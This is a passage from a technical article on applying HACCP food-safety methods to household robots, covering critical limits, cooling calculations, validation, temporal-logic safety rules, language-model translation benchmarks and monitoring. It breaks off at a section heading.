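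In a factory, a change like this would prompt a review of the HACCP plan. A robot has to make the equivalent check in seconds, which is possible only if it has recorded why it treated the earlier step as harmless. A note such as "this celery must be boiled before anyone eats it" would be enough. The note has to be attached to the food, not the recipe, because the robot might put half the celery in the soup and half in a salad. When the planner drops or shortens the boil, it can then look up every food that needed that step.

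Another reader of HACCP Mentor objected that question 3 distracts the team from the step it is assessing. Amanda Evans-Lara replied on the site that if a later step can control the hazard, control is critical at that later step. This is right for a production line, where the later step always happens, but in a home it may not happen. A cautious maker might let the robot rely on a later step only if it is part of the same task and nobody is likely to eat the food in between. The robot would then do some unnecessary washing.

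Cutting the lettuce before the chicken avoids most of these questions, because the board is still clean when the lettuce touches it. But the salad's safety then depends on the order, so the planner must not swap the two steps to save time.

### Why HACCP keeps the list short

HACCP is meant to concentrate control on a few steps. Codex requires monitoring, verification and records at every CCP, but requires them for ordinary hygiene practices only "when appropriate and necessary". A deviation at a CCP also means the food may be unsafe, whereas a business usually responds to a lapse in hygiene by correcting the procedure and keeping the food.

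False alarms are a better reason than paperwork to limit the number of CCPs, since a robot can keep records with almost no effort. Suppose each CCP wrongly stops the robot once in a hundred dinners, independently of the others. With three CCPs, about 3 per cent of dinners are interrupted needlessly. With twenty, about 18 per cent are, and the household will probably look for a way to turn the checks off. Each CCP also needs a validated limit, and nobody has validated limits for many household hazards.

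The evidence that food companies choose too many CCPs is mostly anecdotal. A practitioner commenting on HACCP Mentor reports that many organisations confuse real process controls with prerequisite programmes, and welcomes the new tree as a way to cut the number of CCPs.

A plan with too few critical control points (CCPs) relies on general hygiene to control a serious hazard and has no limit for deciding when the food must be thrown away. The Boar's Head factory relied on sanitation alone to keep *Listeria* off cooked meat. The chicken dinner would have the same weakness if cooking and cooling were its only CCPs.

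Codex has a middle category for hygiene practices that need greater attention. One example is cleaning a mincer, which must be stricter if people will eat the meat raw or lightly cooked. Codex also accepts that some hygiene lapses cast doubt on the safety of the food. One such lapse is failing to clean between foods with different allergens, which is very close to failing to clean between chicken and lettuce.

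A robot's switch from handling raw meat to handling food that people will eat uncooked should probably be a full critical control point (CCP). Restaurants leave this switch to general hygiene practices partly because nobody can track every hand and cloth during a busy service. A robot can at least record what it touches, and Codex allows a critical limit to be something observable. The property rule that keeps contaminated objects away from ready-to-eat food could therefore serve as the limit.

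### From a target to a temperature

Setting a critical limit starts with deciding what outcome is acceptable. Codex Alimentarius' *Principles and Guidelines for the Conduct of Microbiological Risk Management (MRM)* (2007) describes how a government can set the highest level of a pathogen it will accept in food at the time people eat it. A company then works out how much each step must reduce the pathogen and turns that reduction into a time and temperature.

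Microbiologists count reductions in powers of ten. A one-log reduction leaves a tenth of the bacteria alive, and a five-log reduction leaves one in 100,000. ICMSF's *Validation of Control Measures* (2011), from an international commission of food microbiologists, puts the whole calculation in one line:

H₀ − ΣR + ΣI ≤ FSO

H₀ is the starting level of the hazard, ΣR is the total reduction, ΣI is the total increase from growth and recontamination, and FSO, the food safety objective, is the highest acceptable level when the food is eaten. All four are logarithms.

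A sum gives the same answer in any order, which could mislead a team worried about sequence. Suppose chicken starts with 1,000 bacteria per gram, cooking achieves a five-log reduction, and dirty tongs add 100 bacteria per gram. If the tongs touch the chicken before cooking, 0.011 bacteria per gram survive. If they touch it afterwards, the chicken has about 100 per gram, roughly 9,000 times as many. The formula accounts for this difference only if the team calculates the increase from the bacterial count when the tongs touch the chicken. Those 100 bacteria add 0.04 logs to the raw chicken but 4 logs to the cooked chicken. Because the formula covers only living cells, it also would not account for a toxin that formed before the heating, as at Snow Brand.

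To turn a reduction into a cooking time, the team needs two measurements. The D-value is the time at a given temperature that kills 90 per cent of the bacteria, a one-log reduction. The z-value is the rise in temperature that makes the D-value ten times shorter. With a D-value measured at a reference temperature, the D-value at another temperature T is:

D(T) = D_ref × 10^((T_ref − T)/z)

Milk is a good worked example because its published limits are well established. Suppose the robot is making custard from unpasteurised milk. Codex gives 72 °C for 15 seconds as the treatment that reduces *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, by five logs, so D at 72 °C is 3 seconds. Dairies also use a slower treatment, 63 °C for 30 minutes. If the two are equivalent, a drop of 9 °C makes the process take 120 times as long, so z is 9 ÷ log₁₀(120), or about 4.3 °C. The formula then gives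 the time needed at temperatures in between.

| Temperature of the milk | D-value | Time for a five-log reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °C | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 65 °C | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 68 °C | 25 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 70 °C | 9 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 72 °C | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |

Small errors in temperature have large effects. If the robot's thermometer reads 2 °C too high, the milk is only at 70 °C when the reading is 72 °C. Fifteen seconds at 70 °C achieves only a 1.7-log reduction, and nearly 1,900 times as many bacteria survive as at 72 °C. The team therefore has to account for the thermometer's accuracy when setting the limit.

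The formula also assumes that the bacteria die at a steady rate. It is reliable only within the tested range, and ICMSF warns against using such models outside it without further tests.

The team would need D- and z-values for *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* measured in chicken, because the food affects how well bacteria withstand heat. Most makers would skip the calculation and use what ICMSF calls a safe harbour, a limit that authorities have already approved. In the United States, this limit is 74 °C for poultry, measured in the thickest part.

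However the team sets a limit, the result is a yes or a no, even though chicken at 73 °C is not much more dangerous than chicken at 74 °C. Codex acknowledges that the science is probabilistic, but most regulatory decisions eventually have to be either "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

### Cooling, and warm periods that add up

Under the Food Code's two-stage limit, cooked food must cool from 57 °C to 21 °C within two hours and to 5 °C within six hours of the start.

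The stages match the way *C. perfringens* grows. It grows fastest at around 45 °C, where it can double about every ten minutes, and much more slowly at 21 °C. Two hours at 45 °C would allow 12 doublings, a 4,000-fold increase. Real growth within the limit is far lower, because the food cools quickly through temperatures near 45 °C and the spores need time to germinate. For comparison, FSIS allows meat plants no more than a tenfold increase during cooling.

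A single six-hour limit would be weaker because it would allow a stew to take four hours to reach 21 °C and one more to reach 5 °C. Such a stew would have spent much too long at the temperatures where the bacteria grow fastest.

The depth of the container is the easiest thing for the robot to change. In dense food, where heat has to travel out by conduction, cooling time rises roughly with the square of the depth, so halving the depth of the stew makes it cool about four times as fast.

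The two-stage limit covers a single period of cooling. Leftovers may warm up several times, so the robot also needs to track total bacterial growth across these periods. It can divide the length of each period by the doubling time at that temperature to get the number of doublings, then add the doublings together. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. The doubling times in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method.

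| Warm period | Minutes | Doubling time in minutes | Doublings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling near 45 °C after dinner | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| Out at 30 °C while the robot packs a lunch box | 30 | 25 | 1.2 | 2.3-fold |
| On a garden table at 25 °C the next day | 45 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| Total | 90 | | 3.6 | 12-fold |

Each period is well under the limit, but together they exceed it. The calculation leaves out the time bacteria need to start growing, so it errs on the safe side. The robot would need doubling times measured in the kind of food it is storing.

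Cooling limits can also change. Morrison Foerster reports that the 2026 Food Code lets restaurants cool cooked food by an approved alternative method, subject to specified controls. If a robot maker had good temperature data from inside the food, regulators might accept a limit on total bacterial growth instead of two cooling deadlines.

### Evidence that a limit works

A limit copied from a regulation still needs to be validated where the robot will use it. Codex Alimentarius' *Guidelines for the Validation of Food Safety Control Measures* (2008) accept five kinds of evidence, alone or in combination: published research and earlier validations, experiments, data from normal operation, mathematical models, and surveys.

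Published research is the cheapest source of evidence for a limit. But the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) expects a business that relies on it to show that its conditions match the original study's, or that any differences make the food safer. So a robot that measures the temperature of the pan can't rely on a published limit for the temperature in the middle of the meat.

For a new process, a laboratory usually runs a challenge study, in which it adds bacteria to the food and counts the survivors. ICMSF advises starting with a million to ten million bacteria per gram or more, because a large reduction is hard to demonstrate from a small starting number. Researchers often mix five or more strains, because the strain that is hardest to kill may change with the conditions. They should not bring dangerous bacteria into a working food plant, so tests there use harmless stand-ins. Tests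 in a family's kitchen would face the same restriction.

Data from normal operation are well suited to validating a cleaning procedure. In one of the Codex examples, a plant follows its procedure for three to four weeks and tests the food-contact surfaces after cleaning at the end of each day. If the surfaces consistently meet a set standard, the procedure counts as validated, and the plant continues with fewer tests. A robot maker could do the same in test kitchens, provided the kitchens included old cutting boards with deep knife marks and sinks full of dishes.

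Surveys are the weakest evidence that a control works in a home. In another Codex example, a label telling people to refrigerate eggs and cook them until the yolk is firm passes if a survey finds that at least 25 per cent of people would change their habits to follow it. Since people's accounts of their own cooking are unreliable, a robot maker shouldn't assume a household will reheat leftovers just because its members said they would.

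Food companies are responsible for validation, and the regulator checks that they have a sound system for it. Governments may carry out studies for businesses too small to do their own, and CFIA also lets companies hire outside experts. A home robot's maker would have to take the company's role, since no household can run a challenge study. Food inspectors don't visit homes, so an independent laboratory would have to review the results.

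The maker would also have to repeat the validation from time to time. Codex's reasons for revalidation include new equipment, a changed time or temperature, new scientific findings, and unexplained failures. For a robot, these would include a new gripper pad or a software update that changes how hard the robot scrubs.

Codex accepts that for some measures, such as handwashing, nobody can measure the effect on a particular hazard. People wash their hands differently every time. A robot can scrub a board with the same force, for the same time and at the same water temperature, so its cleaning may be easier to validate than a person's. This is another reason to treat washing the board between chicken and lettuce as a CCP.

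### A bathroom and an unattended stove

The decision tree also works for the chlorine hazard in the bathroom. If the maker lets the robot carry bleach or descaler but not both, the prerequisite programme may be enough. If the robot carries both, rinsing before applying the descaler is a specific control. Opening the window afterwards doesn't undo what someone has already breathed in, so no later step helps and the rinse is a CCP.

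Its limit can start from measured effects on people. The US workplace limit for chlorine is 1 part per million in air, which employers must not exceed even briefly. One millilitre of 5 per cent bleach, if it reacted completely, would release about 16 millilitres of chlorine gas. In a closed bathroom of 10 cubic metres, that is 1.6 parts per million. On this rough calculation, the surfaces together may hold at most about 0.6 millilitres of undiluted bleach when the robot applies the descaler.

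Even that may be too much, because gas is more concentrated near the basin than in the room as a whole, and a limit for workers may not protect a child with asthma. The maker would need to measure the gas in real bathrooms and the chlorine left after rinsing. Codex includes available chlorine among the quantities a critical limit can use, so testing the rinse water is one option. A simpler limit is never to use both products on the same visit. It requires no chemistry, but it fails if a parent has left bleach in the toilet.

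Suppose the robot is heating oil on the stove when the doorbell rings. Maintenance won't prevent a fire if the robot leaves the oil heating. Turning off the heat first will, but waiting until it returns may be too late. Leaving the kitchen is therefore the critical control point (CCP), and the strictest limit is that every burner must be off before the robot leaves.

That rule would make it impossible to simmer a stock for three hours while cleaning the bathroom. To allow it, a maker would have to choose how long the robot may be away from the stove. Laboratories can measure how quickly oil heats and when it ignites, but the results depend on the burner, the pan and the amount of oil. A thin layer of oil can become dangerous within minutes, while a full pot of water can't get much hotter than 100 °C until it boils dry. One time limit for both would be too loose for the oil or too strict for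 the stock. A limit on the pan's temperature is easier to justify, because it is closer to the cause of the fire.

No experiment could validate the two-step deadline for adding oil in *SafeMind*, because a step might take a second or ten minutes.

### Where the number is a judgement

A limit depends on two relationships. The first is between the robot's action and the amount of the hazard, such as how long it heats food and how many bacteria survive. The second, the dose-response relationship, is between that amount and harm. Researchers have measured both for some foodborne pathogens and for chlorine, but neither for many household hazards.

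| Limit | What experiments can measure | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking temperature | Survival at each temperature; for some pathogens, illness at each dose | How much illness is acceptable |
| Cooling time | Growth at each temperature | How much growth to allow |
| Cleaning the board | Bacteria left after a given wash | How worn a board to plan for |
| Bleach left before descaling | Gas released; its effects on people | Which person and which room to protect |
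| Time away from the stove | How fast pans and oil heat up | Which pan to assume, and how much risk to accept |
| Time a stair gate stays open | Very little that applies to a particular home | Almost everything |

For the stair gate, the maker could set a limit of two minutes or ten, and no laboratory test could show that either was right. The maker should therefore record the number as a judgement, with the reasons and the name of whoever made it, and not present it as a validated limit. Better still, the maker can avoid needing a number by having the robot close the gate each time it goes through.

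Judgement is needed even when the measurements are good. Codex describes how New Zealand validated a new way of inspecting beef for tapeworm cysts. Under the old method, inspectors sliced many tissues, which spread bacteria from one to another. The new method needed far fewer cuts, but the regulator had required that it protect consumers at least as well as the old one. Based on experiments and a model, the estimated average number of people infected each year nationwide was 1.1 with the old method and 1.3 with the new one. The regulator decided that 1.3 met the requirement because both methods missed most cysts and the estimates were very uncertain.

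## Writing the limits as requirements a machine can check

The team now has a limit for each control point. Software can already check the cooking limit by comparing a thermometer reading with 74 °C. The limit for the cutting board is still in ordinary language: once the board has touched raw meat, nothing that people will eat raw may touch it until the robot has cleaned and disinfected it. A person could apply that rule to a log, but a program needs a version with only one meaning.

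Robot researchers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites surveys that found LTL to be the predominant logic for robot requirements. LTL describes runs that go on forever. Because a dinner ends, LTLf is a better fit. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published this version of LTL for finite runs in 2013.

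### Predicates, traces and operators

A predicate is a statement that is true or false at each step of a run. Three predicates describe the board. "Raw" is true when the board touches raw meat, "ready" when it touches food that people will eat without further cooking, and "clean" when the robot cleans and disinfects it.

A trace lists, in order, the predicates that are true at each step of a run. If the robot cuts chicken, washes the board and cuts lettuce, the trace is {raw}, {clean}, {ready}.

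LTLf uses the standard logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators for time. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines all the time operators using "next" and "until".

| Operator | When it is true at a given step | Value at the start of {raw}, {clean}, {ready} |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | There is a next step, and p is true there | X clean: true |
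| p U q (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬ready U clean: true |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or later | F ready: true |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬raw: false |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step.

### An order test that passes an unsafe salad

*SafeMind*, the household benchmark from an earlier section, defines order more simply. Action p comes before action q if index(p) < index(q), where the index is the action's position in the plan. For the salad, a team might require the wash to come before cutting the lettuce.

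The plan "wash, cut chicken, cut lettuce" passes because the test checks only that a wash (index 1) comes at some point before cutting the lettuce (index 3). But the robot washes a board that is already clean, cuts raw chicken on it, and then cuts the lettuce there without washing it again.

Also requiring the chicken to come before the wash would catch this plan. But the two constraints allow only one order of the three actions, so they reject USDA's recommendation to cut the lettuce first. The wash also has no clear index when the robot washes the board twice or not at all.

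*SafeMind* scores each plan by having GPT-4 compare it with a constraint written in English, such as "action A must precede action B", rather than by computing a score from this definition. The researchers considered rigid programmed rules unworkable for open-ended instructions. GPT-4 might detect the dirty board, but the constraint does not require that check. The definition is adequate where nothing can undo the earlier action, such as taking the plastic off a pizza before baking it.

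The rule for the board has to start from the contamination:

G(raw → (¬ready U clean))

In words, whenever raw meat touches the board, no ready-to-eat food may touch the board until the robot cleans it. On the unsafe plan, the trace is {clean}, {raw}, {ready}. At the first step "raw" is false, so the rule requires nothing. At the second it is true, so the robot must clean the board before any ready-to-eat food touches it. The lettuce comes next and no cleaning follows the raw meat, so the run breaks the rule.

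### When the run ends with a dirty board

If the robot cuts the lettuce first, then the chicken, and the run ends with the board unwashed in the sink, the salad is safe but the run breaks the rule. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) defines "until" as strong, which means the awaited event must happen before the trace ends. The formula therefore requires the board to be cleaned even if nobody uses it again.

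Weak until, written W, removes that demand. In *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), p W q means that p holds either until q happens or until the end of time. The table shows the results of all three tests for every order of the three actions, assuming the board starts clean and washing works.

| Order | Is the salad safe? | Wash before lettuce, by index | Rule with strong until | Rule with weak until |
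|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash, chicken, lettuce | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Chicken, lettuce, wash | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Chicken, wash, lettuce | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Lettuce, chicken, wash | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Wash, lettuce, chicken | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lettuce, wash, chicken | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The index test is right for three of the six orders, the strong rule for four, and the weak rule for all six. A household that also wants the board clean by bedtime can add a separate rule, G(raw → F clean). A board left dirty and a contaminated salad will then appear in the log as different violations.

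The weak rule can also fail if every task starts a new trace. Last night's chicken isn't in this morning's trace, so the robot can slice fruit on the dirty board without breaking the rule. Each new trace must therefore begin with the board's current state.

The team could also write the rule backwards. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) describes a logic with the same expressive power as LTLf that looks into the past, using "yesterday" and "since" (S):

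G(ready → ¬(¬clean S raw))

Whenever ready-to-eat food touches the board, the board must have been cleaned since it last touched raw meat, if it ever did. This rule looks backward, as a robot would when checking its contact history as it reaches for the lettuce, and it avoids the choice between weak and strong until. It can also take less computation to check. Software usually converts a formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as the run proceeds. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows exponentially with the length of a past formula, but doubly exponentially with the length of an LTLf formula.

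### A formula for each class of harm

The other classes of harm need only short formulas too. The robot needs a separate copy for each board, melon or portion of food.

| Class | Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination carried forward | After raw meat, no ready-to-eat food on the board until cleaning | G(raw → (¬ready W clean)) |
| Control undone later | After anything unclean touches the chicken, no serving it until it is cooked through | G(dirty → (¬serve W cook)) |
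| Control applied too late | Once a heat-resistant toxin may have formed, never serve the food | G(toxin → G ¬serve) |
| Time that adds up | No serving food while its total growth is over the limit | G(over → ¬serve) |
| Missing earlier step | No cutting the melon until it is washed | ¬cut W wash |

The rule for a control undone later would flag the chicken dinner, because the same tongs handle the raw meat and then the cooked meat. The toxin rule has no exception for cooking, so heating the food later doesn't lift the ban.

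The bathroom needs a pair of rules, one for each order of the two products:

G(bleach → (¬descaler W rinse))

G(descaler → (¬bleach W rinse))

If a parent has already poured bleach into the toilet, "bleach" must be true at the first step, before the robot has done anything.

The formulas are short because most of the complexity is in computing the predicates. Software has to replay the contact history to set "dirty" correctly. *SafeManip* uses software to work out how contamination spreads between objects, then passes the result to the formula as a predicate.

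### Minutes, running totals and toxins

LTLf counts steps, not minutes, so it can't directly express the Food Code's two-hour limit for cooling from 57 °C to 21 °C. Timed logics attach numbers to the operators. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, give the example of an oven that must be off within ten minutes of being on:

G(OvenOn → F≤10 OvenOff)

They offer it only as an illustration, because the household simulators they used don't model time accurately enough to test it. In the same notation, the full cooling limit would be G(start → (F≤120 below21 ∧ F≤360 below5)), where "start" marks the moment the food cools to 57 °C.

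Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018) applied timed logic to robot risk assessment in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*. They modelled factory robots and the people beside them in a language called TRIO, whose basic operator, Dist(p, d), means that p is true d time units from now, or in the past if d is negative. Their software uses formal verification to check every sequence of actions the model allows, including human errors, for hazards whose risk is too high. A human assessor then confirms the remedy.

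A robot maker can also keep the plain logic and put the timer outside it. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, describe a mine rover that must leave a blast zone within 60 seconds of placing a charge. A predicate represents the deadline, so the formula itself contains no arithmetic. The first cooling deadline would become:

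G(start → (¬deadline U (below21 ∨ eaten)))

Strong until is the right choice here because a run that ended early with the chicken still warm would satisfy weak until. The "eaten" condition prevents a false alarm when there are no leftovers.

A deadline still isn't enough for warm periods that add up, like those of the leftovers in the previous section, so the rule needs a running total of growth. *LeanLTL* (2025) describes an extension called LTLfMT, which replaces predicates with statements from another theory, such as arithmetic. With it, the rule could add each step's growth to the total and compare the total with the limit of 3.3 doublings. It is simpler to have an ordinary program keep the total and set "over" when the total passes the limit.

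The same total shows how much time is left. Favarò and Saleh (2016), in *Temporal Logic for System Safety Properties and Hazard Monitoring*, divide a measured quantity by its maximum, so that a value of 1 means the accident has begun. In their example, an oil tower is filling with liquid, and dividing the remaining height by the rate of filling gives the time until the tower overflows. After the first two warm periods, the leftovers have used 2.7 of their 3.3 doublings, which gives a value of 0.82. At the assumed rate of one doubling every 50 minutes on a garden table at 25 °C, they have about half an hour left.

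Live bacteria and toxin need separate predicates, and cooking may reset only the bacteria predicate to false. A check that used a single "contaminated" predicate, reset by cooking, would have passed the Snow Brand milk. A formula covers only the portions named in its predicates, so software must also copy the toxin predicate to every new portion or mixture.

Some gaps in LTLf don't involve clocks. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that LTLf is strictly less expressive than regular expressions, a common way of describing patterns in text. For instance, if one button switches a burner on and off, an LTLf formula can't express whether the burner is on using the presses alone, because that depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even. Adding a predicate that directly reads the burner's state solves the problem.

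### Borrowing patterns that others have tested

Experts also make mistakes when specifying order. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen before the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula. The correct version adds ¬office U kitchen, which requires the robot to stay out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

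To avoid such mistakes, engineers reuse patterns, which are formulas with blanks to fill in. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published an influential set in 1999. Their absence pattern forbids an event, and an engineer can limit the ban to the period after one event and until another. The board rule fits this pattern because it forbids contact with ready-to-eat food after contact with raw food until the board is cleaned.

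Menghi and colleagues drew up 22 specification patterns for mobile robots from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. They could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications using these patterns. Most of the patterns concern where a robot goes, but some can also be used for food. For example, "future avoidance", which permanently bars a robot from a place after some event, has the same form as the toxin rule.

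The "past avoidance" pattern resembles the melon rule, since it forbids entering a place until some condition is met. But it uses strong until, which requires the condition to be met eventually, whereas Dwyer's equivalent uses the weak form, which does not. Under the robot version, every run in which the robot left the melon alone would break the rule, because the wash never happened.

Structured English makes patterns easier for non-programmers to check, so a microbiologist could correct a rule without learning formal logic. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* uses FRETISH, a format with separate fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. In that style, the board rule might read: "When the board touches raw meat, the robot shall, until the board is clean, keep ready-to-eat food off it."

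### Letting a language model write the formulas

A robot maker with dozens of worksheet rows may ask a language model to translate them into formulas. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues tested this kind of translation on three sets of sentences, counting a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. Their own translator is a small model that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

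| Translator | Robot errands (678 sentences) | Formula structures absent from the training data (1,992) | Mine rover commands (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' small model | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The middle column contains nested formulas, in which one temporal operator sits inside another, as in the board rule. Its sentences are about colours, so it is only a rough guide to kitchen rules. Even at the best figure, 97.2 per cent, a reviewer still needs to check the rules. If each of 30 rules has that chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 43 per cent.

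Translators often make errors when matching words to the robot's predicates. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier translators chose the right operators in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. When the predicates also had to match the system, the better one was right in only 39 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. A translation of the board rule could have the correct logic and still use a predicate for "rinsed" where the team meant "disinfected".

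Automatic checks on the formula alone don't find such errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2 per cent of the system's formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. With *LTLGuard* (2026), the well-formed share of a small model's output (Mistral-7B) rose from 10 to 92.8 per cent, but only about 40 per cent of translations were correct.

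Example runs are a better check. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) pairs every rule in its benchmark with one run that satisfies it and one that breaks it. A HACCP team could do the same with a few more runs per rule. The six orders in the salad table would have exposed the problems with both the index test and the strong until, and a microbiologist could mark each order safe or unsafe without seeing a formula.

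### SENTINEL and its three levels

*SENTINEL* tests language models at three levels. At the first, the model translates English safety rules into LTL, and software checks whether each formula is equivalent to the correct one. At the second, the model writes a plan, and software checks it against the correct formulas. At the third, the model controls a simulated robot, and software merges several runs of each task into a tree and checks every branch.

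| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans both successful and safe | Simulated runs both successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop in the last column to execution details. For example, a robot may carry a lit candle past a towel because its path planner doesn't account for fire. But the plans and the runs come from different simulators and tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. DeepSeek V3.1 translated the most rules correctly but was among the worst at acting safely, so a model's skill at writing formulas is a poor guide to how safely it will control a robot.

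Rules about order were easier to translate than rules about forbidden states. Four leading models, including GPT-5, got 95 to 99 per cent of the ordering rules right, but only 37 to 79 per cent of the rules about forbidden states. The ordering rules were mostly simple, such as turning an appliance off at some point after turning it on.

Formulas helped more in checking behaviour than in giving instructions. When the same four models received the rules as formulas instead of English, the share of successful and safe plans rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 revised its actions after feedback, and the share of successful and safe runs rose by 14.6 points when the feedback came from the formula checker, compared with 8.5 points when it came from another copy of the model acting as judge. That judge missed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe runs, which is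 a reason for caution about any benchmark that relies on an AI judge.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

An "if … then" rule is true whenever its condition is false. If the robot's camera never recognises raw meat, "raw" is never true, and every run satisfies the board rule. In a harmless example from *SafeManip*, the cross-contamination rule never triggers in LIBERO, one of the paper's two simulators, so a clean result there is not evidence of good hygiene. A reviewer should check how often each rule triggered as well as how often the robot broke it.

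Missing predicates are harder to notice because the formula doesn't mention them. The board rule doesn't cover the knife, for example, and testing that rule won't reveal the omission. The reviewer has to check the flow diagram to make sure that everything that touches food has its own predicates and that some sensor or program sets them. A predicate can also have the wrong meaning. One of *SENTINEL*'s example rules forbids putting food in a cooker unless it is "clean". If the software marked raw chicken as unclean, the robot would have to wash it before cooking, which can spread bacteria around the sink.

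Other rules are so strict that no useful plan satisfies them. *SENTINEL* illustrates ordering with a pair of rules for a knife:

G(KnifeHeld → X Cut) ∧ G(Cut → X KnifeDown)

If "KnifeHeld" stays true for as long as the knife is in the gripper, it is still true during the first cut, so at the next step the robot must both cut again and have put the knife down. Even carrying the knife from the drawer to the board breaks the rule. Checking whether any run satisfies the formula would not reveal the fault, because a robot that never picks up a knife satisfies it.

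Rules can also conflict with the task. In one of *SENTINEL*'s example prompts, the goal for "Cook some food" requires the oven to be on at the end, while a safety rule requires it to be off at some point after it has been on. If the run stops when the robot reaches the goal, no plan can meet both requirements. For each ordinary household task, the reviewer should therefore have software search for a plan that completes the task while obeying every rule.

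## Monitoring the limits and acting when one is missed

The formula for the cutting board can prevent harm only if software checks it while the robot cooks and the robot has instructions for what to do after violating it. These two jobs are monitoring and corrective action in HACCP, which has detailed rules for both.

### Measuring something quick

According to an American advisory committee's HACCP guidelines, published by FDA, microbiological tests seldom work for monitoring because they are too slow to act on and can miss contamination. Dairies instead check how hot the milk was and for how long. These measurements can stand in for a bacteria count because validation has already shown how many bacteria survive a given treatment.

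Some proxies are closer to the hazard than others. The guidelines describe two factories that must both heat beef patties to 68 °C for 16 seconds. One measures the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven. The other measures the oven's temperature and humidity, the belt speed and the thickness of the patties, which together determine the temperature inside. A home robot should put a probe in the meat rather than rely on indirect measurements like these, because chicken thighs vary in thickness and the household may change the pan.

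No measurement shows that the cutting board is clean as reliably as a thermometer shows that food is cooked. The robot can record what touched the board, along with the water temperature, detergent and scrubbing time of each wash. These records show that the robot followed the cleaning procedure, but only validation can show that the procedure removes bacteria.

Under Codex Alimentarius, companies should monitor continuously where they can, as with temperature. Otherwise, how often they check should depend on how the control fails, since a sieve breaks suddenly but a cold store may warm up gradually. Codex also advises adjusting the process when readings trend towards a deviation, before one occurs.

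Suppose the robot puts a deep container of leftover chicken at 57 °C in a refrigerator at 4 °C. Half an hour later, the middle of the food is at 47 °C, so the gap between food and refrigerator has shrunk from 53 to 43 degrees. If the gap keeps shrinking by the same proportion every half hour, the food will take about two hours and 43 minutes to reach 21 °C, which misses the two-hour limit. The robot still has 90 minutes to prevent that. If it divides the food between two containers at half the depth, the food should cool about four times as fast and reach 21 °C about an hour after cooling began.

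School kitchens can record the same process by hand. One sample chart in the Institute of Child Nutrition's *Validating and Monitoring the Cooling Process* has columns for the times at which food reaches 70 °F (21 °C) and 41 °F (5 °C), and others have a column for corrective action. A robot with a probe in the food could fill in the same charts from readings taken every minute.

### How the checking interval sets the amount of suspect food

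According to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, corrective action must cover all affected food made since the last monitoring check. The time between checks therefore determines how much food a company may have to throw away.

For example, a canteen robot makes 40 salads an hour, eight hours a day, and dips its grippers in disinfectant between ingredients. One check finds the disinfectant too weak. Nobody knows when it became too weak, so every salad since the last good check is suspect, plus any that the robot made while staff waited for the result:

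suspect salads = salads per hour × (hours between checks + hours until the result)

| Check | Time between checks | Time until the result | Suspect salads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor in the disinfectant | 1 minute | None | About 1 |
| Test strip | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 21 |
| Test strip | 4 hours | 1 minute | 161 |
| Bacterial swab of the grippers | 1 working day | 2 working days | 960 |

By the time the swab result arrives, people have eaten most of the 960 salads.

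Codex notes that finding the cause can reduce or increase the amount of suspect food. If a log shows that someone diluted the disinfectant at 11:40, only the salads made after that are suspect. If the test strips had expired, the last "good" check is unreliable, and the suspect period starts earlier.

A home robot touches many things besides food. If it finds that a gripper pad has split and is holding chicken juice, everything that gripper has touched since its last inspection may be contaminated, which might include bread, a refrigerator handle and a child's cup. If the robot has kept a record of what it touched, it can list these items in seconds.

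### Turning a formula into a monitor

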